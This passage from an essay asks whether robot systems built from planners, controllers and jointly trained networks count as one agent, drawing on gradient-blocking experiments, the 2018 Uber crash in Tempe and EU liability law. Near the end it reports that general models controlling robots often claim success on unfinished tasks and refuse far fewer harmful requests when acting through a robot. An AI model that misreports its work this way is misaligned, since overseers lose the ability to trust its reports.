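| Driving | Yes | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Driving | No | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Re-implementation of π0.5 | Yes | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| Re-implementation of π0.5 | No | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | Yes | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | No | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Letting the gradient through helped in every row, and it helped most when there were no action tokens. This fits the idea that tokens and gradients are partial substitutes, since each gives the vision-language part information about movement. In the small network, either −0.5 or −0.32 is enough to move w₂ in the right direction.

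These results don't refute Driess and colleagues. Hancock and colleagues worked only in simulation and trained each version only once. They trained their arm models mainly on a 350-hour dataset, whereas Physical Intelligence used more than 10,000 hours for the published π0.5. The order of training also matters. When they first trained the driving model's vision-language part alone, with action tokens, the model completed 64.8% of the route with the gradient blocked and 64.6% without the block. Some of the versions that let the gradient through also caused more collisions.

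Who turns out to be right matters little for counting agents. Suppose a manufacturer trains two versions of the kitchen robot, one with the stop-gradient and one without. In both, the planner's internal states reach the controller while the robot works, and editing those states could change the path of the arm. If a gradient were necessary for unity, the version without the stop-gradient would be one agent and the version with it would be two, even if the version with it followed instructions better. Once the factory froze the weights, no gradient would pass through either version, so a mistake such as dropping a pan would not lead to any correction.

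A defender of the learning sense could reply that the path of the correction doesn't matter, since the same demonstrated movement still corrects both parts of the insulated robot, though by separate routes. That's reasonable, but it would also make the two cooks one agent, because the same dropped pot corrects both of them. Gradient flow is evidence about how two parts came to fit each other, but it doesn't settle whether they are one agent.

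### A pedestrian with changing labels

The responsibility sense is easier to see in an accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from Uber's recordings and found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

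| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
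| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The system predicted an object's path from its classification and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or about to travel along its lane like ordinary traffic. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

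The mistake then affected the braking. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the design suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within Uber's limit on braking, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. An alarm sounded, the system planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

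The system reported no sensor or software failures during the trip. Each stage followed its rules, and much of the fault was in how the stages interacted. A path-prediction test that used objects with stable labels could easily have missed it.

The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The other was that the brake module had no rule to arbitrate between the systems if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its brake prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real brake might have done worse.

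### Many causes and many people

The NTSB traced the crash precisely but did not place responsibility on one party alone. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. If she had been paying attention, she could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, rarely checked on the one who remained, and had failed to manage the known limits of its software. The pedestrian had crossed where Arizona law didn't allow it, and the state had no process for checking the safety of such tests before they began.

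If unity required a single answer to who was responsible, the driving system would not count as one agent. But most of these people were outside the system, and it would be strange for the number of agents in a car's software to depend on whether the operator was looking at her phone.

Boer and Sileno (2026) explain in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that responsibility and design are still connected, because when a system made of many parts acts in settings that matter to people, its architecture also distributes duties, access to information and the burden of producing evidence. Uber's design gave the operator the duty to brake during the one-second delay but did not alert her when the delay started. An investigator needs to consider this to judge her fairly, whether or not the software counts as one agent.

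Robots in general also have faults whose causes and symptoms don't match one to one. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 projects. It classed 118 of the causes as specific to robots that use AI, such as a model's output not matching what the next component requires. Only 39 of these had a one-to-one match between cause and symptom. In 47 cases several causes produced one symptom, and in 32 one cause could produce several symptoms.

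Tracing faults may still be possible, because each type of cause was concentrated in a few modules. For example, 20 of the 31 faults in AI models or their training data were in the learning module. Liao and colleagues suggest that engineers can use such patterns to decide where to look first. But they included only bugs that somebody could reproduce or had documented in detail, so their data probably omit the faults that nobody could diagnose. They also give no comparable figures for ordinary software bugs, which made up most of the 885, so it is unclear whether AI makes faults harder to trace.

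### How joint training can hide a fault

The module whose adjustment would most reduce an error may not be the one responsible for it. Before training, the small network moved the arm half as far as it should. Doubling either weight would have fixed this, and so would any other pair of weights whose product is 2. The gradient for w₁ was four times as large as the gradient for w₂, which shows only that the movement was more sensitive to w₁, not that the controller was at fault.

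Fault is easier to assign if z has an agreed meaning. Suppose z is meant to be the distance to the pan in decimetres, and the pan is two decimetres away. The planner's output of 2 is then correct, and the controller is at fault. But joint training may not preserve this meaning. One robot might finish with w₂ = 4 and w₁ = 0.5, and another with w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 2. Both move the arm by 2. If a repair shop puts the first robot's planner into the second robot, the arm moves by 8, although neither part is defective by itself.

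Investigators could check the Tempe car's label "bicycle" against what was on the road and say it was wrong. A latent vector passed between two jointly trained networks may have no meaning that people can check this way. Joint training uses the final error to correct both networks, but it can leave investigators with no standard for judging either one alone.

A stop-gradient might help an investigator locate a fault. The vision-language part of an insulated model can produce action tokens, so an engineer could decode them after an accident and compare them with what the arm did. If the tokens described a good movement and the arm made a bad one, the fault would most likely be in the action expert. The experiments on insulation measured performance, not how easy faults are to find, so they don't show whether this would work.

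### Logs, probes and component tests

Engineers' simplest reply to the charge that jointly trained robots are hard to investigate is to record everything. We know what Uber's software predicted 2.6 seconds before the crash only because it was logged. But a log of latent vectors would contain only lists of numbers, and a robot's written reasoning may not match its movement. In one comparison by Hancock and colleagues, letting the gradient through made the predicted path more accurate, but the written explanations scored slightly worse.

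The probes and edits that researchers use on vision-language-action models can also help explain accidents. An investigator could replay an accident, replace one internal state at a time and see which replacement would have prevented it. This would identify a cause, but more than one replacement may work, and somebody still has to decide which part should have behaved differently.

When each part has a specification, component tests are good at finding faults such as a broken camera. But they often miss a rule that discards useful information between two working parts, so engineers also need to test the whole system. After the crash, Uber simulated the same events with newer software, which kept an object's previous positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block. According to Uber, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5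 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But the software contained several changes, so the simulation doesn't show which of them would have saved her.

Together, these methods make joint training much less of an obstacle than it first appears. They also work on systems that nobody would call one agent. An investigator could use logs and replays to trace the cause of a collision between two delivery robots from competing companies, but even a complete explanation would not make the robots one agent.

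### One product with several liable companies

The law can hold someone responsible even when the cause of harm is hard to find. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It also treats a digital service as part of a larger product if the product needs that service for one of its functions and the manufacturer supplied the service or agreed to its connection. The kitchen robot's planner would count as part of the robot even if it came from a different company and ran on a server in another city.

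If a defect causes the robot to scald someone, that person can claim full compensation from the robot's manufacturer. If a defective planner caused the robot's defect, they can also claim from the planner's supplier. Each company is liable for the whole amount, but the injured person can collect it only once. The companies can then settle their shares between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can also be liable.

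Under the directive, claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, so good logs may help either side. The directive therefore separates being answerable for an action from being able to trace it, which the responsibility sense combines, because a company may have to answer for an action that nobody has fully traced.

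The directive came into force in December 2024, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. That is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover robots that reached the market earlier.

The directive groups a robot's parts into one product so that an injured person doesn't have to work out which supplier wrote which piece of software. This purpose has nothing to do with which parts select actions or share representations. The legal grouping therefore doesn't show that the robot is one agent, just as a toaster is one product but contains no agent.

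Liability can also change while the machine stays the same. If the robot's manufacturer bought the planner's supplier and merged the two businesses, one company, rather than two, would be liable for both parts. The planner would still run on the same server and send the arm controller the same instructions, so the merger couldn't change how many agents the robot contains.

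## How current robot systems fare on the tests

Counting the agents in a real robot means looking at how its parts work rather than who supplies them, because a merger between two suppliers leaves the robot's software unchanged. The evidence varies a lot in quality. Some verdicts below rest on a published design, which shows what each part receives and sends. Others rest on a maker's claims, which here include the maker's own trials, because the maker chose the tasks and decided what to show. Independent measurements, in which outsiders ran or edited the system, are the best evidence and the rarest.

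### Helix: two networks trained together

Helix, which Figure announced in 2025, controls a humanoid's upper body. According to Figure's *Helix*, it consists of two neural networks. Seven to nine times a second, System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, condenses the request, the camera image and the position of the hands into one latent vector. System 1, which has 80 million parameters, receives the latest vector as well as the images and hand positions themselves. It generates movements 200 times a second, or more than 20 times for each new vector.

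Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of demonstrations. It used the error in the movement to adjust System 1, then passed that error back through the latent vector to adjust System 2. System 2 is slower, so its vector always describes a slightly older image than the one System 1 is using. Figure built the same delay into the training.

Helix does well on the shared representations test. The adapted version of π0.5 could act without using its plan because its action expert received the instruction directly, but Helix's System 1 receives no language. In one demonstration, someone asked for "the desert item" and the robot picked up a toy cactus. If other objects were within reach, information about which one to take must have reached System 1 through the latent vector. This is an inference from the published design, and Figure reports no experiment that tests it by editing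 the vector.

It is harder to say which part of Helix is the decision-maker, partly because nobody can read a decision off a latent vector. The choice of what to do seems to depend on System 2, but Helix uses an extra output from System 1, an estimate of what percentage of the task is complete, to determine when to stop. The two networks together are therefore a better candidate for the decision-maker than System 2 alone.

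Figure calls Helix "one neural network" with a single set of weights, but also says that separating Helix's two systems lets engineers improve each one on its own. Both statements can be true, since engineers can redesign one network and then train the pair again.

The phrase "a single set of weights" is also a poor guide to the number of agents. Figure had two robots put away groceries together, each running a copy of Helix with the same weights on its own processors. The robots coordinated through requests such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right", and each adjusted to the other's movements as it saw them.

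### "A single neural system" with three layers

In 2026 Figure extended its system to the whole body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the result as "a single neural system that controls the full body directly from pixels". It has three layers:

| Layer | Receives | Sends | Updates per second | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Images and language | Latent goals | 7–9 in the original Helix | Together with System 1 in the original Helix |
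| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, body position, latent goals | A target for every joint | 200 | Together with System 2 in the original Helix |
| System 0 | Joint positions, motion of the base, targets from System 1 | Commands to the motors | 1,000 | Separately, in simulation |

System 0 is a 10-million-parameter network that keeps the robot balanced while it follows System 1's targets. Figure trained it to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments. Figure says this training took place entirely in simulation and doesn't mention any gradient reaching System 0 from Systems 1 and 2. If there was none, an error in loading a real dishwasher could not have adjusted System 0. The announcement also doesn't describe how Figure trained Systems 1 and 2 for Helix 02, so the published evidence for joint training comes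 from the original Helix.

The phrase "a single neural system" is accurate in some senses but not others. All three layers are neural networks, and System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Control of the limbs is also more unified than it used to be. System 1 controls the legs and arms together, while many older robots had separate controllers for walking and grasping and a program that switched between them. Joint control is useful because lifting a stack of plates, for example, changes how a robot has to balance. The robot in Figure's video can also close a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. But a request still passes through three networks before it reaches a motor, and one of those networks was trained separately with a different objective.

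System 0 also never receives an image. System 1's targets reach the motors only through System 0, so the claim that one network connects "every onboard sensor" directly to every motor is too strong. A robot that walked well but went to the wrong cupboard would still fully satisfy System 0's training objective. System 0 therefore resembles the arm controller that adapts only to tracking error. That controller counted as a second agent in a detailed model but could be part of one agent in a coarser one.

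The evidence that the layers work well together is a demonstration by the robot's maker, Figure. The robot spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, a sequence of 61 actions, and Figure says that nobody intervened. The company doesn't say how many attempts it made or how often the robot failed. One good run shows that the layers can work together for four minutes, but it gives little indication of what happens when they conflict.

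Figure has since shown a newer version, Helix 2.5 (Jin, *Гуманоидный робот впервые заходит в незнакомый дом и сразу начинает работать*, September 2026). It can do some chores in homes it has not encountered before, although a fixed programme still limits what it does (Губайловский, *Роботы-гуманоиды Helix осваивают уборку в незнакомых домах*). The verdicts here are for Helix 02 and may not apply to Helix 2.5, because success in new homes doesn't show how the layers exchange information.

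### Pelican-Unify 1.0

*Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, presents a more fully joint design. Its vision-language part takes in images, the instruction, past movements and the robot's current position, then writes out how the scene should change and which movements would bring that about. The model projects this part's final internal state to a latent vector, z. A generator then uses z to produce the movements and a short video of the expected future in the same process.

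Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

L = λ_text L_text + λ_video L_video + λ_action L_action

The weights λ set how much the errors in the text, video and movements count. All three errors send gradients back through z, so training pushes z to carry information useful for all three outputs.

The generator has access to the model's reasoning only through z, but it also receives recent camera images so that it can continue the video, and the video and movement computations exchange information inside it. The generator could therefore work out a movement from the images and make little use of z, much as the adapted π0.5 made little use of its plan. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* reports no experiment that edited the text or z and measured the effect on the arm. The design supports the conclusion that the parts share a representation, but we don't know how much the movements depend on it.

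The developers wanted to show that joint training doesn't make a model worse at each job than a specialist, and compared it with other models in three areas:

| Task | Pelican-Unify 1.0 | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images, average of eight benchmarks | 64.7 | 58.2 (Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct) |
| Moving two simulated arms, 50 tasks | 93.5% | 95.9% (MotuBrain) |
| Predicting video, overall score | 66.03 | 64.24 (WorldScape v0.2) |

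These are strong results for one model, but unification may not have caused them. Pelican-Unify's vision-language part started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, so the first row compares the same model before and after further training. Two of the eight benchmarks, both about physical scenes, account for 48.8 of the 51.7 points gained in total. On the five general benchmarks, the change was at most 0.4 points. Training on robot data might have produced the same gains without any link to the generator.

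MotuBrain, in the second row, isn't a narrow specialist either, since it also came fourth in predicting video. But there is no comparison with a model of the same size, trained on the same data, in which each of the three errors adjusts a separate part. Without that comparison, the fairest conclusion is that joint training did not ruin any of the three abilities.

*Pelican-Unify 1.0* makes its strongest claim about a real robot arm. The developers trained the arm to plug in a network cable and, separately, to waterproof a connector, then gave it a single instruction to do both. The paper claims "substantially stronger" performance on such combined tasks than the best modular rival, but gives no success rates for either system.

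### π0.5: a subtask, then a movement

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 to generate first a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements to carry it out, at 50 movements a second. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* treats the subtask as a visible decision about how to proceed, so the stage that generates it performs part of a decision-maker's function, even though it shares weights with the stage that produces movement. The next subtask doesn't by itself show whether the model classified the last one as a success.

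More independent evidence exists on π0.5 than on Helix or Pelican-Unify because outside researchers can run and edit it. Their edits confirmed that its two parts use the same information. The evidence on agreement is less favourable because the instruction, or the plan in the adapted version, often had little effect on the arm's movements.

Verdicts about how π0.5 learned don't apply to its successor, π0.6, in which Physical Intelligence blocked the gradient between the two parts.

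### Planners that instruct a separate controller

Hi Robot, another system from Physical Intelligence, uses separate models for the two jobs. A vision-language model chooses the next step about once a second and sends it in words to a controller. It also takes account of what the user says, so the user can correct the robot during a task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes a remark by Hi Robot's developers that "the separation of roles at the model level is not fundamental to this design". This is a reason not to decide whether a robot is one agent by counting its networks. Engineers could train one network to do both jobs, roughly as in π0.5, and it might choose the same steps and make the same movements.

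Hi Robot's planner is a fairly good candidate for a single decision-maker, judging by its published design. A replacement experiment would strengthen the case. The design does less well on the test of shared representations, because the controller receives a short command rather than the planner's view of the scene.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics line also has two models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reasons about the task and directs Gemini Robotics 1.5, which produces the movements. The movement model also writes out reasoning between its actions, so the robot has two sources of reasoning. The reasoning model might plan to clear the glasses first while the movement model reasons about the nearest plate. It is not known how often such conflicts happen or which model prevails.

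There is a clearer case that the newer Gemini Robotics-ER 2 is in charge. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, one version of its interface cancels unfinished reasoning and pending tool calls when the user interrupts. For example, if somebody says "not that pan", the planner can cancel its plan and the pending command to the arm.

An arm can keep moving after a planner asks to cancel a command, because the controller must first accept the request and the movement must then come to an end. A planner that doesn't wait for the arm to stop may send a new command while the arm is still carrying out the old one. Whether ER 2 has effective control authority therefore depends partly on the controller and the software between ER 2 and the controller.

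### General models with a harness

A general model can also operate a robot without any training on robots. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) introduce uni-robot-agent, a harness that gives such a model tools for moving the arms, locating objects and checking results. They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and with models whose weights anyone can download, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

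This arrangement comes closer than Helix to having an identifiable decision-maker. The model chooses a tool, receives a report and a new image, and decides whether to continue or try something else. For example, the movement tool reports how far the gripper ended up from its target and why it stopped. The model can compare this with an image to check whether the gripper is holding anything.

The next table shows the success rates of different combinations of model and harness on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. RoboProbe, RPent and GAP are other harnesses.

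| Model | Harness | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | RoboProbe | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | RPent | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GAP, which also uses π0.5 | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | uni-robot-agent | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | RoboProbe | 22.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | uni-robot-agent | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | None | 6.9% |

Changing the harness while keeping the same model raised the success rate from almost zero to one in four, and changing the model while keeping the same harness nearly doubled it. This is roughly the kind of replacement experiment that can show which part of a system makes the decisions, and it suggests that the model and harness make them together. The evidence is indirect, though, because a harness can also raise the success rate by making movements more accurate, without affecting any decision. The conditions also differed. Yuan and colleagues took the result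 for Astra with RoboProbe from another team, while in their own runs they clarified some ambiguous task rules and allowed up to three hours per attempt.

The harness also gives the parts a shared record. If the arm moves after the camera takes a picture, a tool that combines the old picture with the new camera position will miscalculate where the pan is. Yuan and colleagues therefore store each image with the camera settings and the robot's position at that moment, and the model and the tools work from this record. The parts thus share a memory that an engineer can read, rather than a latent vector.

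The natural verdict on the common objective test is one agent with tools. The movement tool is a fixed program, while the model can change its behaviour without a change to its weights. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra learned to handle objects with a real arm, without demonstrations, by tracing each failure to the step that caused it. The experiment doesn't establish which goal the model was adapting to, but the model fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent better than a frozen controller that repeats the same grasp does.

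General models do worse on agreement. They often report success when a task isn't finished. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped the tools from revealing whether a task had succeeded, so the models had to judge for themselves. One system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and another's from 42.0 to 26.1. In another experiment, six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when they controlled a real robot. Their refusals in text are therefore a poor guide to their refusals when controlling a robot, although the text and robot trials were separate, so no model contradicted itself in the middle of a task.

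On a real two-armed robot, Yuan and colleagues compared their agents with π0.5 and with Dream-1, a model that predicts both video and actions. Astra scored 80.5 out of 100 across 19 tasks, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 53.5, π0.5 47.75 and Dream-1 43.5. The comparison was uneven because only the general models, Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, received depth measurements, and only π0.5 had ten hours of demonstrations for each of its training tasks.

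The largest gap was on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, where Astra scored 20 out of 20, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 13, and π0.5 only 6. The Pelican-Unify paper argues that modular systems struggle with such combinations. These results suggest otherwise, at least when the planner is a strong general model.

The general models' failures were often geometric. To locate an object without depth measurements, a model must identify the same point in images from two cameras. The tool rejected 31.5% of attempts by even the best model on this measure, GPT-6.1 Sol, because the points it picked were too inconsistent. Earlier Qwen models made errors in roughly half to four fifths of their geometric calculations, for example by converting positions between cameras in the wrong direction. Such an error sends the arm to the wrong place even when the plan is sensible.

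### Delays and missing parts

Modular robots can also be slow. *Generative AI in Embodied Systems* (Wan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 modular systems, most of them in simulation and most with GPT-4 as the planner. Each step took 10 to 30 seconds, and a whole task took 10 to 40 minutes. Language models accounted for 70.2% of the delay on average, although in one system planning and carrying out physical movements took almost half the time.

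They also switched off one module at a time in six of the systems. Without memory, the systems needed 1.61 times as many steps and succeeded 27.7% less often. Without the module that checks whether the last action worked, they needed 1.88 times as many steps and succeeded 33.3% less often, although this module caused only 8.6% of the delay. This supports including the judgement of outcomes in the definition of a decision-maker. Switching off communication between agents made comparatively little difference, partly because most messages were redundant. In one system, agents communicated in only 20% of the steps for which they had prepared a message.

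Wan and colleagues found that very large memories slightly reduced the performance of an earlier generation of models, because the planners lost track of details. By contrast, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of attempts on a set of memory tasks while keeping the whole attempt in its context.

Newer models still have this delay, however. Astra took an average of 18.3 seconds for each response on those memory tasks. When researchers used it to plan a humanoid's walk, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computing. The simulator paused during each call, but in a real kitchen, things would keep changing while the robot waited.

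*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* defines the age of an observation as

Δt = t_effect − t_capture

where t_capture is when the robot recorded what it saw and t_effect is when the resulting action takes effect. Somebody who walks at one metre per second moves about 14 centimetres between two updates of Helix's upper network, but more than 18 metres while Astra works on one response. For those 18 seconds, only the lower layers can react to anything new, so over that time they are hardly coupled to the planner.

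A robot can be much less safe when the world keeps moving while its model is computing. Researchers tested eight models on a set of difficult simulated navigation routes, first with the world paused while each model was computing and then with the world still moving. The models completed about the same share of the routes in both tests, but collisions rose by a factor of 12.3 when the world kept moving. The share of runs that were both successful and safe fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. A modular robot that looks well coordinated in a paused simulation can therefore behave quite differently in a house.

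Better scheduling helps robots finish tasks faster. In uni-robot-agent, the model can continue reasoning while the arm moves. Swapping two blocks took 12.5 minutes this way, compared with 34.7 minutes when the model and the arm took turns. Yuan and colleagues saw shorter times on all five tasks they tried, by 4.8% to 73.7%, but they ran each task only once per method.

### Joint and separate designs on the same tasks

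To test whether joint training makes a better robot, researchers would need to compare robots that differ only in whether their parts learn together, with the same demonstrations, sensors and number of parameters. The closest experiments, on blocked gradients by Hancock and colleagues and by Driess and colleagues, produced conflicting results. Each compared ways of training one architecture, rather than comparing a robot like Helix with one like Hi Robot.

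Other comparisons use the same tasks but change much more. On RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded in 6.9% of attempts, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with the GAP harness, which can also use π0.5, succeeded in 16.1%. On another set of simulated tasks, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports success rates of 53.0% for π0.5 alone and 94.0% for a system in which Astra combined π0.5 with other tools, although the two figures come from different evaluation set-ups.

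The extra success might come from what Qwen3.8-Flash-Next learned before it controlled a robot, rather than from using a separate planner. The model has 125 billion parameters and a general model's training, and nobody gave π0.5 equivalent resources. A single network of that size, trained to both plan and move, might do just as well.

Tightly coupled designs do better on speed, but the long delays in other designs come mostly from large models and long reasoning, so they are not strong evidence against separate parts. Helix updates its latent vector several times a second because its upper network has only 7 billion parameters and runs on the robot. A separate planner of the same size could also run on the robot and send its commands in words.

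### The systems against the tests

In the table, "design" means that the verdict follows from a published design, "claim" that it rests on the maker's statements or trials, and "independent" that it rests on outsiders' measurements. The single decision-maker column uses the weaker version of the test, which lets the lower layers make some decisions. The original version also required a memory that lasts from one task to the next. The AEROS design includes such a memory, but the evidence doesn't show that any of these six systems has one.

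| System | Single decision-maker | Shared representations | Common objective | Agreement | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 | Not known | Between the top two layers (design) | Bottom layer has its own training objective (design) | Not known | One company integrates every layer (design); tracing faults: not known |
| Pelican-Unify 1.0 | Partly: states what it will do (design) | Yes (design); effect on movement not known | One weighted training error (design); goal in use not known | Good (claim, no rates) | Written reasoning to inspect (design); reliability not known |
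| π0.5 | Partly: names the subtask (design) | Yes (independent) | Not known | Mixed (independent) | Some causes traceable by editing (independent) |
| Hi Robot | Probably the planner (design) | Little: commands in words (design) | Not known | Not known | Readable commands (design) |
| Gemini Robotics | Probably the reasoning model (design) | Not known | Not known | Not known | One company makes both models (design); tracing faults: not known |
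| uni-robot-agent | Model and harness together (design and claim) | A shared record (design) | One agent with tools (inferred from design) | Often wrong about success (independent, with other harnesses) | Readable records (design), several suppliers |

No system does well on every test, partly because the same design choice affects two tests in opposite ways. A latent vector helps a robot pass the shared representations test but makes its decisions and mistakes harder to trace, and commands in words have the reverse effect. Pelican-Unify and π0.5 use both words and latent states, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the words may not control the arm.

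The accountability column shows that the number of companies responsible for a robot has little to do with how many networks it uses. Figure is responsible for all three layers of Helix 02, although it built the original System 2 on an open model developed elsewhere. A household that ran uni-robot-agent with Astra might have to deal with OpenAI, the arm's manufacturer and whoever maintained the harness. It would at least have a record of every command, because the harness gives each request an ID and records whether the robot carried it out. The harness does this so that a lost message doesn't make the robot repeat an action.

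Missing test results can also make a robot look more unified than it is. π0.5 is rated "mixed" on agreement because outsiders edited its plans and instructions and published what happened. Figure has reported no comparable test of Helix 02, so Helix 02's "not known" should not count as a better result than "mixed".

The common objective column has the weakest evidence because applying the test requires engineers to retrain parts of the robot, which is expensive. Makers normally publish what they trained a network to do and how often the finished robot succeeded, which doesn't show what each part adapts to. Helix 02 would be a good system to test first. Figure could reward System 0 for getting the dishes into the rack instead of for moving like a human, and check whether it learned to move differently while Systems 1 and 2 stayed the same.
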